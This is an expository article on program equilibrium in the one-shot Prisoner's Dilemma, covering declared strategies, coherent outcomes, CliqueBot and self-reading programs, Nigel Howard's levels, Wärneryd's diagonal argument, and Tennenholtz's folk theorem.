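# Program equilibrium and checking declared strategies in tournaments of game-playing programs

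## What a program game is and what a player declares in one

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses the player's moves. Each program can read the full source code of the others before it chooses. Game theorists and logicians have studied these games since the 1980s, and hobbyists have run tournaments of them. Researchers study them mostly because two selfish players who meet only once can cooperate, and neither gains by backing out. This cooperation holds only if the players' announced strategies are compatible and their programs actually follow them.

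### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The *base game* is the ordinary game whose moves the programs choose, usually the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who must each confess or keep silent.

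Two players, Row and Column, each cooperate (C) or defect (D). They move at the same time, and they play once. The standard payoffs are those of Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, with Row's number first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns Row one point more whatever Column does, so game theorists say that D *strictly dominates* C. Column is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

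Howard thought this the most powerful argument for defecting, and listed two more. One is caution, since a defector gets at least 1 while a cooperator can get 0. The other is that mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. At (C, C) either player gains a point by switching to D, and at (C, D) the cooperator does. At (D, D) a player who switches alone loses a point, and promising to cooperate doesn't change any of these payoffs.

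### Programs in place of moves

In a program game, each player submits a program. Neither player sees the other's program before submitting, but each program receives the other's text as input when the match starts and can use it in any way its author likes. Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who works on these games, gave a deliberately silly example in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). A program could cooperate if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a".

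The formal definition comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player chooses a program from a set that an agreed programming language fixes in advance. The chosen programs together determine each player's move (or a probability for each move), and the moves determine payoffs in the base game. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player would get a higher payoff by switching programs while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

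With two players the condition fits on a line. Write p₁(p₂) for the move that program p₁ makes after reading p₂, and u₁ for player 1's payoff. Then for every alternative program q that player 1 might have submitted,

u₁( p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁) ) ≥ u₁( q(p₂), p₂(q) ),

and the same holds for player 2 with the roles exchanged. On the right-hand side q occurs twice. It picks player 1's move, and it is also the text that player 2's program reads. The dominance argument compares Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed, and in a program game a player who changes programs cannot hold the opponent's move fixed.

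The earliest example of a cooperative equilibrium uses CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact textual copy of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium when programs can read each other, since no program gets more than 1 against one that defects whatever it reads.

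Several people found this independently. R. P. McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, reached the result in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard, at the London School of Economics, learned of it just before his own paper went to press. He had started from an old argument by Anatol Rapoport that two perfectly rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, since both do better under (C, C) than under (D, D). Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument" and wanted to examine it without getting into free will and backwards causation. He therefore replaced the people with programs, so that "my opponent thinks as I do" became a factual claim about two program texts.

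He got the idea of letting players see how their opponents think from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's complete text) written on their foreheads. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Ariel Rubinstein treated the same game in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz named the equilibrium in 2004.

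### What a player can declare

The programs read each other during the match, but their authors must decide earlier, using only what the other authors make public. What an author makes public is called a *declared strategy*, and it can be a statement of intention in words, a conditional rule in a formal language, or the text of the program.

The easiest way for a player to declare a strategy is to describe it in words. In 2013 a member of the discussion site LessWrong ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The rules let entrants describe their programs to one another but not copy code. An entrant posting as "wubbles" announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. In the same post, wubbles said the source would stay secret and advised the other entrants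 to evaluate their own submissions accordingly.

Taken literally, the announcement rules out only cooperation with programs that defect against CooperateBot. The program could defect against everyone else too, so a program that always defects would satisfy the announcement. Another commenter replied, perhaps joking, that wubbles had really submitted a program that *defects* only if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, none under the name wubbles, so it does not show which program the announcement described.

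The announcer also had an incentive not to follow through. An entrant who believed the post had a reason to write a program that cooperates with CooperateBot, which under the standard payoffs means accepting 2 when 3 was available. The announcer could then benefit from these kinder programs while defecting against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why others should expect a player to act on an intention they can observe when ignoring it pays. The question applies even when intentions are completely visible, which they were not in the 2013 case, because a player can change an intention between showing it and acting.

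A formal rule removes the ambiguity. In a language that defines its terms exactly, "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" has one meaning, and anyone can check whether a given pair of moves satisfies it. But the rule does not specify how a program can find out what its opponent will do, and sometimes it does not determine a move. If both players declare this rule, (C, C) and (D, D) each satisfy both declarations. An earlier proposal was to compute the moves by looking for combinations that satisfy every player's rule at once. LaVictoire and colleagues object that in many interesting cases there are several such combinations, or none.

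The strongest declaration is the program's own text. Tennenholtz attributed its strength to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. The opponent reads the same program that chooses the move, so the player has no chance to change their mind in between. Tennenholtz thought this gave a precise meaning to the sentence "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly describes a conditional strategy in this setting as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, rather than an intention that a player forms.

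Source code is hard for people to read, so an author who publishes it usually adds a sentence describing what it does. Other entrants may rely on that description.

### Two faults

A declaration can go wrong in two ways, and the remedies have little in common.

*Misrepresentation* occurs when a player's declared strategy differs from what their program does. Suppose Row and Column both declare "I will cooperate whatever you do". The declarations are compatible because one pair of moves, (C, C), satisfies both. But Row's program always defects, so if Column's program cooperates as declared, Row gets 3 and Column gets 0. Comparing the declarations would not reveal this; someone has to examine Row's program. Misrepresentation can also be accidental, when a program doesn't correctly implement its author's strategy. After the 2013 results came out, one commenter asked whether anyone had checked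 the entries for such errors.

*Contradictory declarations* are declared strategies that no combination of moves can satisfy together. In the standard example, Row declares "I will do the same as Column" and Column declares "I will do the opposite of Row". Column's declaration is false if the two moves match, and Row's is false if they differ.

A program can fail to play as declared even when both authors are honest. Suppose Row's program runs Column's program to find its move and then copies that move, while Column's program runs Row's and plays the opposite move. Each program does what its author declared against any opponent that simply returns a move. When the two play each other, however, each waits for the other's result and neither returns a move. An inspector who examined either program alone would find nothing wrong with it, because the problem arises only when they play each other.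 A referee can break the deadlock by entering a default move of D for both, but (D, D) fits Row's declaration and violates Column's.

A false declaration can also hide a contradiction. Suppose Row still declares "the same as Column" but has submitted a program that always defects. Column's program runs it, gets D, reverses that to C, and the match ends normally with 3 for Row and 0 for Column. The two declarations cannot both be true, but neither program hangs, so a referee who watched only for hanging programs would miss the contradiction.

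A *coherent outcome* is a combination of moves in which every player makes the move its declared rule calls for. A game between the imitator and the opposer has none. A game between two imitators has two, (C, C) and (D, D), so something other than their declarations must determine which one occurs.

### Reading, halting and proving

Much of what follows from here depends on four ideas from computing and logic.

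A program can read its own text. In some tournaments the organiser passes the text in as an extra input. In others, the program can reconstruct it with a technique programmers call *quining*. The program stores only its working half as data and uses that data twice, once as the text of the working half and once as the text of the stored half. It therefore doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself, which would have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on without end. Howard's paper gives one version in ordinary English and another in a few dozen lines of BASIC.

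A program *halts* if it finishes and gives an answer. Programs that run each other may never halt, as with the imitator and the opposer, and the payoff table has no row for a player who makes no move, so every program game needs a rule for this case. Howard required an answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Tennenholtz used a language without loops, in which every program must halt. The 2013 tournament stopped each program after ten seconds. If a program had not answered by then, it was scored as though it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as though the program had defected, so running out of time was never better than defecting.

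A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof, and can also search for one by going through every possible list up to some length. The statement "program X, given text Y, returns C" translates into a statement about whole numbers. LaVictoire and colleagues work mainly in Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. When X halts and returns C, a proof always exists, because the step-by-step record of the run serves as one, though it may be far too long to find. But some true claims that a program will run for ever have no proof.

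A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never gets 0. An unsound system might prove that an always-defecting program cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate and get 0 while its opponent got 3. Failing to find a proof does less harm. If two programs each cooperate only when they find a proof, and neither finds one, both defect and get 1 instead of 2.

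## Choosing a language in which declared strategies cannot contradict each other

Whether declarations can contradict each other depends on the language in which players write them. Suppose a tournament allows only four rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, do what the other player does (the imitator), and do the opposite (the opposer).

Write r for Row's move, c for Column's move, and opp(x) for the move that is not x, so that opp(C) = D. Each declaration is then an equation. Row declares r = C, r = D, r = c or r = opp(c), and Column declares c = C, c = D, c = r or c = opp(r). A coherent outcome is a pair of moves that solves both equations. The 16 pairings have these solutions, with Row's move first:

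| Row's rule | Column: always cooperate | Column: always defect | Column: imitator | Column: opposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | (C, C) | (C, D) | (C, C) | (C, D) |
| **Always defect** | (D, C) | (D, D) | (D, D) | (D, C) |
| **Imitator** | (C, C) | (D, D) | (C, C) or (D, D) | none |
| **Opposer** | (D, C) | (C, D) | none | (C, D) or (D, C) |

Twelve pairings have exactly one solution. In each of them at least one player's move is a constant, and the other equation follows from it. If Row imitates and Column always defects, for example, then r = c and c = D, so r = D. In the remaining four pairings each equation refers to the other player's move:

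| Pairing | Equations | After substitution | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, imitator | r = c, c = r | r = r | 2 |
| Opposer, opposer | r = opp(c), c = opp(r) | r = opp(opp(r)) = r | 2 |
| Imitator, opposer | r = c, c = opp(r) | r = opp(r) | 0 |
| Opposer, imitator | r = opp(c), c = r | r = opp(r) | 0 |

Two imitators both score higher in the solution (C, C), where each gets 2, than in (D, D), where each gets 1. With two opposers, neither solution is better for both players, because one gives Row 3 and Column 0 and the other does the reverse.

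In all four difficult pairings, Row's move depends on Column's and Column's depends on Row's. Some proposed languages rule out this circularity. Others allow it, so an organiser who uses one must decide what happens when a match has no coherent outcome or more than one.

### Rules that refer only to lower levels

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nigel Howard was probably the first to study conditional strategies of this kind systematically. He published a book on the subject, *Paradoxes of Rationality*, in 1971. He is not the J. V. Howard whose 1988 paper supplied the standard payoffs.

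Nigel Howard arranged games in levels and let a rule refer only to lower levels. On the lowest level, both players choose plain moves. One level up, Row still chooses a plain move, but Column chooses one of the four rules for responding to it. On the third level, Row decides for each of Column's four rules whether to cooperate with it, which gives Row 2⁴ = 16 rules to choose from. If Column then responds to those 16, Column has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules to choose from.

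Cooperation is not stable on the second level. If Row cooperates, Column gets 3 by defecting, so Row defects too, and the only equilibrium is for Row to defect and Column to choose "always defect". On the third level a cooperative equilibrium appears. Column imitates, and Row cooperates with an imitator and with nobody else:

| Column's rule | Row's move | Column's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
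| Imitator | C | C | 2, 2 |
| Always cooperate | D | C | 3, 0 |
| Always defect | D | D | 1, 1 |
| Opposer | D | C | 3, 0 |

Column does best by imitating. Row cannot improve either, because defecting against an imitator gives Row a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Every higher level also has an equilibrium in which both players get 2.

Contradictions cannot arise, because the referee works out the moves in a fixed order. Row's rule takes Column's rule as its input and gives Row's move, and Column's rule then takes that move as its input and gives Column's move. The drawback is that the players must be on different levels, so two imitators can never play each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how the players would decide which level to play on, and which of them would be the imitator.

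In a tournament the organiser could draw lots for the roles. This does not help on the second level, where each player would submit a plain move for going first and one of the four rules for going second. That makes eight strategies, and the only equilibrium is to defect in both roles. A draw does work on the third level. If each player submits the imitator for the lower role and the selective rule from the table for the upper one, both get 2 whichever roles they draw, and neither gains by changing either part of its submission. The organiser still has to announce the level in advance, and entrants cannot use rules from a higher level.

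### Comparing texts

Tennenholtz removed the circularity by limiting what a program can check about its opponent. In his loop-free language, a program can compare the opponent's text with its own, and the result does not depend on any player's move. Every match therefore has exactly one outcome. The same is true of the self-recognising programs of J. V. Howard and McAfee, which always return an answer, as LaVictoire and colleagues note.

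The drawback is that entrants cannot write rules about what the opponent does. "I cooperate if you cooperate" has to become "I cooperate if your text is the same as mine", and an opponent whose program behaves identically but contains one extra space fails the test. Testing for identical behaviour instead would not fully solve the problem, because no program can carry out that test correctly for every pair of programs in a general-purpose language.

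### Conditions on the other player's behaviour

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, wanted players to be able to say "I'll cooperate if he will" and refer to the other player's behaviour rather than the text of his program. They replaced programs with decision trees. For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a tree has a branch to C with a condition and a branch to D with the negation of that condition, so the tree means "I cooperate if and only if the condition holds". The condition may mention any player's move, even the player's own. In a game of several rounds, the tree has a layer of branches for each round, and a condition can refer to past, present or future rounds.

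An outcome picks one path through each player's tree. It is coherent if every condition along the chosen paths is true in that outcome. The definition does not involve payoffs, so a coherent outcome need not be an equilibrium or even a sensible result for any player.

One of their examples has three coherent outcomes, which no pairing of the four simple rules can produce. Row cooperates if and only if both players cooperate. Column defects if and only if both players defect. The organiser can test the four pairs of moves one at a time:

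| Moves | Row's rule | Column's rule | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | satisfied | satisfied | yes |
| (C, D) | broken: Row cooperates, though not both do | broken: Column defects, though not both do | no |
| (D, C) | satisfied | satisfied | yes |
| (D, D) | satisfied | satisfied | yes |

Because conditions can mention a player's own move, a declaration can also contradict itself. "I cooperate if and only if I defect" has no coherent outcome against any opponent. If both players declare "I cooperate if and only if I cooperate", all four pairs of moves are coherent.

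Small changes in a rule's wording can change which outcomes are coherent. Van der Hoek and colleagues consider the rule "I cooperate if and only if, given that I cooperate, he cooperates as well", and report that two players who use it still have both (C, C) and (D, D) as coherent outcomes. This is a mistake, because only (C, C) is coherent under their own definitions. In their logic, "if I cooperate, he cooperates" is true whenever I defect. A player who defects therefore meets the condition for cooperating, which contradicts the rule, so two players who use it must both cooperate. But the same rule has no coherent outcome against a player who always defects, since cooperating makes the condition false and defecting makes it true.

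Deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is *NP-complete*, although checking whether a given outcome is coherent is quick. This means that a method whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the trees exists only if P = NP. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove NP-completeness by turning a logical formula into a game. Each yes-or-no variable in the formula becomes a player who may coherently make either of two moves. Another player has a tree with a coherent path only if the others' moves make the formula true. The game then has a coherent outcome exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is the standard NP-complete problem. Counting the coherent outcomes is as hard as counting the choices of values that make the formula true.

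This hardly matters for a one-shot match between two players, because a referee has only four pairs of moves to test. But there are about a billion combinations with 30 players, and about a million with two players over ten rounds.

An organiser can avoid the search by forbidding circular dependencies, in which a decision depends on itself, either directly or through other decisions. Without them, there is exactly one coherent outcome. The referee finds it by first settling the decisions that depend on nothing, then those that depend only on decisions already settled. Rules that refer only to earlier rounds never create circular dependencies. For example, two players who cooperate in the first round and afterwards copy each other's previous move have one coherent outcome, cooperation throughout. If both instead copy each other's *current* move, every round has two coherent outcomes, and a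 ten-round match has 1,024.

A one-shot game has no earlier rounds, so forbidding circular dependencies means that at most one of two players can make their move depend on the other's. This is stricter than necessary, because two players who both use the "given that I cooperate" rule depend on each other and still have a single outcome.

Van der Hoek and colleagues also translated their trees into *logic programs*, sets of rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one". A *supported model* of such a program is a set of facts that satisfies every rule and includes only facts that some rule justifies. Coherent outcomes correspond one to one with supported models, so software that finds supported models can list the coherent outcomes of a match. The more demanding *answer set* approach initially leaves both moves undefined when two imitators play, because each player's only reason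 to cooperate is that the other does. When van der Hoek and colleagues add a rule that each player makes exactly one move at a time, the answer sets match the coherent outcomes too.

### Commitment devices and contracts

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet used *commitment devices* instead of programs in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). Each player chooses a device, which determines the player's move in response to the other player's device. A simple menu of devices might contain one that cooperates only with a copy of itself and one that always defects. The description of the menu gives a move for every pairing, so each match has one outcome.

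Their title refers to folk theorems, which describe the payoffs that equilibria can produce. In the original folk theorems, the same players repeat a game forever, and an equilibrium can give them any achievable payoffs that are above each player's *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because Column can hold Row to 1 by defecting but cannot push Row any lower if Row defects. Kalai and his co-authors proved a counterpart for games played once with commitment devices.

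In a tournament, the organiser has to write the menu. This is a problem because people usually enter to invent strategies, and they cannot do that if they must choose from a list.

In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes have each player write a contract in a formal language of arithmetic, so every contract has a Gödel number. The contract defines a function that takes the Gödel numbers of the other players' contracts and returns a move. A player can thus promise to cooperate if the other contract has the same number as their own. Together, the submitted contracts determine every player's move.

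Their folk theorem applies under complete information, when every player knows everyone's payoffs. Equilibrium contracts can then support any combination of moves that gives each player at least their minimax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma those combinations are (C, C) and (D, D), since in the other two the lone cooperator gets 0, which is below the minimax payoff.

However, a computer cannot calculate every definable function. In the contract "cooperate if the program with this number eventually halts", the condition is either true or false, but a referee may have no way of finding out which. Definable contracts work as a theory of what players could agree to, but a tournament that had to run them could admit only computable ones.

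### Danielson's Prolog players

The philosopher Peter Danielson restricted his players much less. In *Artificial Morality* (Danielson 1992), he ran a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken to find out whether players with moral constraints would do better than those without. He wrote the players in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a review of the book, quotes his remark that Prolog goes a long way towards an "automatic argument testing machine". Each player could read and run the others' code, and they met in single encounters.

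Two of the players matter most here. The *conditional cooperator* follows an idea of the philosopher David Gauthier, who called it constrained maximisation: cooperate if the other player would cooperate in response, and otherwise defect. Danielson's own *reciprocal cooperator* adds a requirement. It cooperates only if the other player would respond to cooperation with cooperation *and* to defection with defection. Against opponents who use the four simple rules, the definitions give these results, with the payoff to Danielson's player first:

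| Opponent | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C (2, 2) | D (3, 0) |
| Always defect | D (1, 1) | D (1, 1) |
| Imitator | C (2, 2) | C (2, 2) |
| Opposer | D (3, 0) | D (3, 0) |

The conditional cooperator and the reciprocal cooperator differ only against an unconditional cooperator, whom the reciprocal cooperator exploits. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, compares them to two merchants. The conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocally cooperative one does so only if the buyer bargains. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson answered with the evolutionary argument that conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, which sustains the players who exploit them, whereas reciprocal cooperators drive out both. Philipps found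 this unacceptable as a model for law and compared it to a farmer killing all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

The reciprocal cooperator follows the same rule as Row in Nigel Howard's third-level equilibrium. Column was a level below Row in that equilibrium, so Row always had a complete rule to respond to. Danielson's players had no levels, and a reciprocal cooperator could meet its own copy. Each copy's move would then depend on how the other responds, and the definition does not determine what either does.

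Danielson solved this with approximate versions of both players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these cooperate with their own copies, and his reciprocal cooperator also gets 2 against his conditional cooperator. A programmer can instead make copies cooperate by having the player compare texts first, cooperate at once if they are identical, and analyse the opponent only if they differ. The circle remains for near copies. If two conditional cooperators differ only in the name of one variable, each still runs the other to learn its response, and neither ever moves.

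Danielson's versions could not play every opponent either. Whether a match between such programs ends depends on how their authors wrote them. An imitator and an opposer that run each other may loop, and so may two opposers, even though the two opposers' declarations have two coherent outcomes. A loop therefore does not prove that the declarations contradict each other.

### Why no language can include every strategy

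A language without these restrictions would let players see each other's strategies completely and respond in any way at all. Wärneryd (1997), in *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection*, observed that this idea is logically inconsistent. Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, gives the proof, starting from a small game of Gauthier's.

In that game each player chooses between two publicly visible dispositions. A constrained maximiser cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. A straightforward maximiser always defects. Two constrained maximisers get 2 each, and players in any other pairing get 1 each, so both players being constrained maximisers is an equilibrium.

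Wärneryd asks why there are only two dispositions. A player who can see which one the opponent has could also cooperate with both, or only with straightforward maximisers, which makes four. But the original two are then incomplete, because they don't specify how to treat the two new ones. There are 16 ways of responding to four dispositions and 65,536 ways of responding to 16, the same numbers as in Nigel Howard's levels. The list is never complete, because there are always more ways of responding to the dispositions on it than there are dispositions.

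Even an infinite set cannot contain every possible strategy if a strategy assigns a move to each strategy that the opponent might have. For any set S of strategies, we can define a new strategy that, on meeting any s in S, plays a different move from the one s plays against itself. This strategy differs from each s in its move against s, so it is not in S. The argument works for any game in which players have at least two moves.

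Each of the languages described so far escapes by giving something up, and the new strategy, called the *diagonal rule* after the form of the proof, makes it possible to see what:

| Language | What happens to the diagonal rule |
|---|---|
| Nigel Howard's levels | It exists, but only on a level above the strategies it refers to |
| Tennenholtz's text comparison | Nobody can write it, because it depends on how other programs play |
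| Decision trees | Conditions refer to moves and not to whole strategies; the self-defeating rules that players can write have no coherent outcome |
| Commitment devices | The menu leaves it out |
| Definable contracts | No formula in the language defines it |
| Danielson's Prolog players | An entrant can write it, but it never halts against its own copy |

Wärneryd proposes sorting the strategies into classes and letting each player observe only the opponent's class. With two classes, a strategy consists of two moves, one against each class, so there are four strategies: CC, CD, DC and DD. If the first class contains only CD and the second contains the other three, CD cooperates with itself and defects against the rest. When both players choose CD, each gets 2, and a player who switches to any other strategy meets defection and gets at most 1. The same equilibrium exists if the first class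 also contains CC, so a player doesn't have to recognise exact copies, only to know that the opponent belongs to a class whose members cooperate with each other.

There are always more strategies than classes, so players cannot fully observe each other's strategies, and the diagonal argument does not apply. *Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) shows that for any finite two-player game, a suitable set of classes has equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to any achievable pair above the minimax payoffs. The construction assumes that somebody sorts the strategies correctly. Wärneryd points out that if players reported their own strategies, they would have reason to lie, and the equilibrium would fail.

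### Restricting the language or fixing a default

An organiser can therefore choose a restricted language, such as text comparison or non-circular rules, in which every match has exactly one outcome. Alternatively, the organiser can choose a richer language and publish a default outcome for matches that would otherwise have none. The default affects how people play, so the organiser has to choose it carefully.

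Suppose an imitator meets an opposer. If the default is (D, D), both get 1. Always defecting guarantees at least that much, so nobody profits from causing a contradiction. If the default is (C, C), both get 2, and an entrant loses nothing by contradicting an imitator instead of cooperating with it. The opposer would then earn 2 from imitators and 3 from unconditional cooperators, while an imitator would earn 2 from each.

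A hostile entrant can exploit a rule that scores both players 0, even though the rule looks like a stronger deterrent. By submitting an opposer, the entrant can hold an honest imitator to 0, which is less than the base game guarantees to anyone who defects. If entrants may use only the four simple rules, a player who always defects never incurs the penalty, because each of those rules has a coherent outcome against a constant. The penalty would then encourage unconditional defection, which program games are supposed to avoid. In a richer language, even a constant defector can incur the penalty, because an opponent who declares "I cooperate if and only if I defect" leaves any match without a coherent outcome.

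The default (D, D) is the safest of the three, but it lowers some scores unnecessarily if the organiser applies it to every match that fails to finish. Two imitators that run each other also loop, and they would get 1 each even though (C, C) satisfies both declarations. If the declarations are formal rules, the organiser can test the four pairs of moves before the match and use the default only when no pair satisfies both declarations. The organiser can also publish a rule for choosing when several pairs do, such as taking the one both players prefer, or tossing a coin if there is none. Two imitators would then get 2 each, and two opposers would average 1.5.

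When no outcome is coherent, any default makes at least one player's declaration false. The organiser can fix this by writing the default into the language, so that the opposer's full declaration becomes "I do the opposite of the other player, or D if our rules have no coherent outcome". When an opposer meets an imitator, (D, D) then fits both declarations. The language must not include rules that mention the default, because an entrant could then declare "I cooperate if and only if the default makes me defect", which would bring back the contradiction.

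## Cooperating with exact copies by comparing program text

CliqueBot needs only a language in which a program can compare two texts:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text = my_text:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

The name comes from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, because the program cooperates only with the "clique" of its own copies. Howard had called it MIRROR. With the standard payoffs, the proof that two copies form a program equilibrium takes four steps:

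1. If Row and Column both submit CliqueBot, each program finds that the texts match. Both play C, and each player gets 2.
2. Suppose Row submits some other program q instead. Column's CliqueBot compares q with its own text, finds a difference and plays D.
3. Row then gets 0 if q plays C and 1 if q plays D.
4. Row therefore loses at least one point by switching. The game is symmetric, so Column does too.

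The second step holds whatever q does, so the proof covers every q. CliqueBot also never gets 0, because it plays C only against an exact copy, which also plays C because it faces an exact copy of itself.

Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other program once. A defector gets 1 in each of its nine matches and scores 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, and scores 13. A lone CliqueBot among nine defectors would score 9, the same as they do, so looking for copies would not lower its score.

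### How a program gets hold of its own text

The pseudocode assumes that `my_text` is available. Tennenholtz built it into his language as a keyword, MY PROGRAM, which stands for the text of the program that contains it. The 2013 tournament had no such keyword. The sample entry in *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* takes only the opponent's program as input, so anyone entering CliqueBot had to write a program that could reconstruct its own text.

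Howard's BASIC program of 1988 does this in 37 lines:

| Lines | Contents | First line | Last line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–180 | 18 instructions | `10 linenum = 0` | `180 STOP` |
| 190–360 | The text of the same 18 instructions, stored as data | `190 DATA linenum = 0` | `360 DATA STOP` |
| 370 | End marker | `370 END` | |

The program goes through its stored data twice to reproduce its own lines, and compares each one with the next line of the opponent's program. On the first pass it puts a line number in front of each stored instruction, which reproduces lines 10 to 180. On the second pass it puts a line number and the word DATA in front of each instruction, which reproduces lines 190 to 360. Finally it checks for `370 END`. It prints "Different Program" and stops at the first mismatch, or prints "Same Program" if it finds none. An entrant would replace these messages with the moves D and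 C, and change the matching DATA lines.

The same trick works in any general-purpose language. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives it from the *recursion theorem*, a standard result about computable functions. The theorem guarantees that, for any computable rule that turns two texts into a move, some program follows the rule with its own text as the first of the two.

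### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Comparing texts can support many outcomes besides (C, C). Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). A set of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can reach it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least their minimax payoff.

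To prove that such payoffs are possible, Tennenholtz has all the players submit the same program. It contains a part for each player, which is either a move or a probability for each move. It also lists, for each player, the moves with which the others can hold that player to the minimax payoff. When the program runs, it does the following:

1. It compares every other player's program with its own text.
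2. If player i's program differs, it plays its share of the punishment for player i.
3. If all the programs match, it looks up which player it is playing for and plays that player's part.

The third step is how identical programs can make different moves. If everyone submits this program, everyone gets the intended payoff. If one player submits anything else, all the other programs detect it and punish that player, who then gets at most the minimax payoff. The intended payoff is at least that high, so nobody gains by switching. If two players deviate at once, the program punishes only the one with the lower number, but a Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by switching alone.

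No program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma can give a player a payoff below 1, since that player could switch to a program that always defects and get at least 1.

The word "independently" matters in some games. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they miss each other. They could average 1.5 each by tossing a shared coin to pick the café. If they choose independently, the best equal average is 0.75 each. Tennenholtz's programs have no shared coin, so his theorem does not cover the average of 1.5.

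In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, a shared coin adds nothing. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their expected payoffs are

player 1: 1 − p + 2q  player 2: 1 − q + 2p.

Both start from the 1 they would get for mutual defection. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.

Now suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 0.6. Player 1 gets 1 − 1 + 1.2 = 1.2, and player 2 gets 1 − 0.6 + 2 = 2.4. Both payoffs are above the minimax payoff of 1, so the theorem applies, and both players submit this program:

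```
if opponent_text is not my_text: play D
if I am player 1: play C
if I am player 2: play C with probability 0.6, otherwise play D
```

Player 1 gets half as much as player 2 but cannot do better by switching, because player 2's program defects against any other program, which leaves player 1 with at most 1. To defect more often, player 2 would have to change the 0.6 in its program. The program would then no longer match player 1's, and player 2 would also get at most 1. An equilibrium can be even worse for player 1. For example, if the programs have player 2 cooperate with probability 0.5 instead, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2.5.

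The theorem therefore shows which payoffs are possible, but it gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another, and an equilibrium need not be fair. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that any base-game equilibrium where nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium, with programs that ignore their input.

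The players have to settle on one equilibrium themselves, and both get lower payoffs if they fail. If player 1 submits CliqueBot and player 2 submits the unequal program, the texts differ and both get 1. A player who can publish a program first and cannot withdraw it therefore has an advantage. Once player 2 has committed to the unequal program, player 1's best reply is to submit the same text and accept 1.2.

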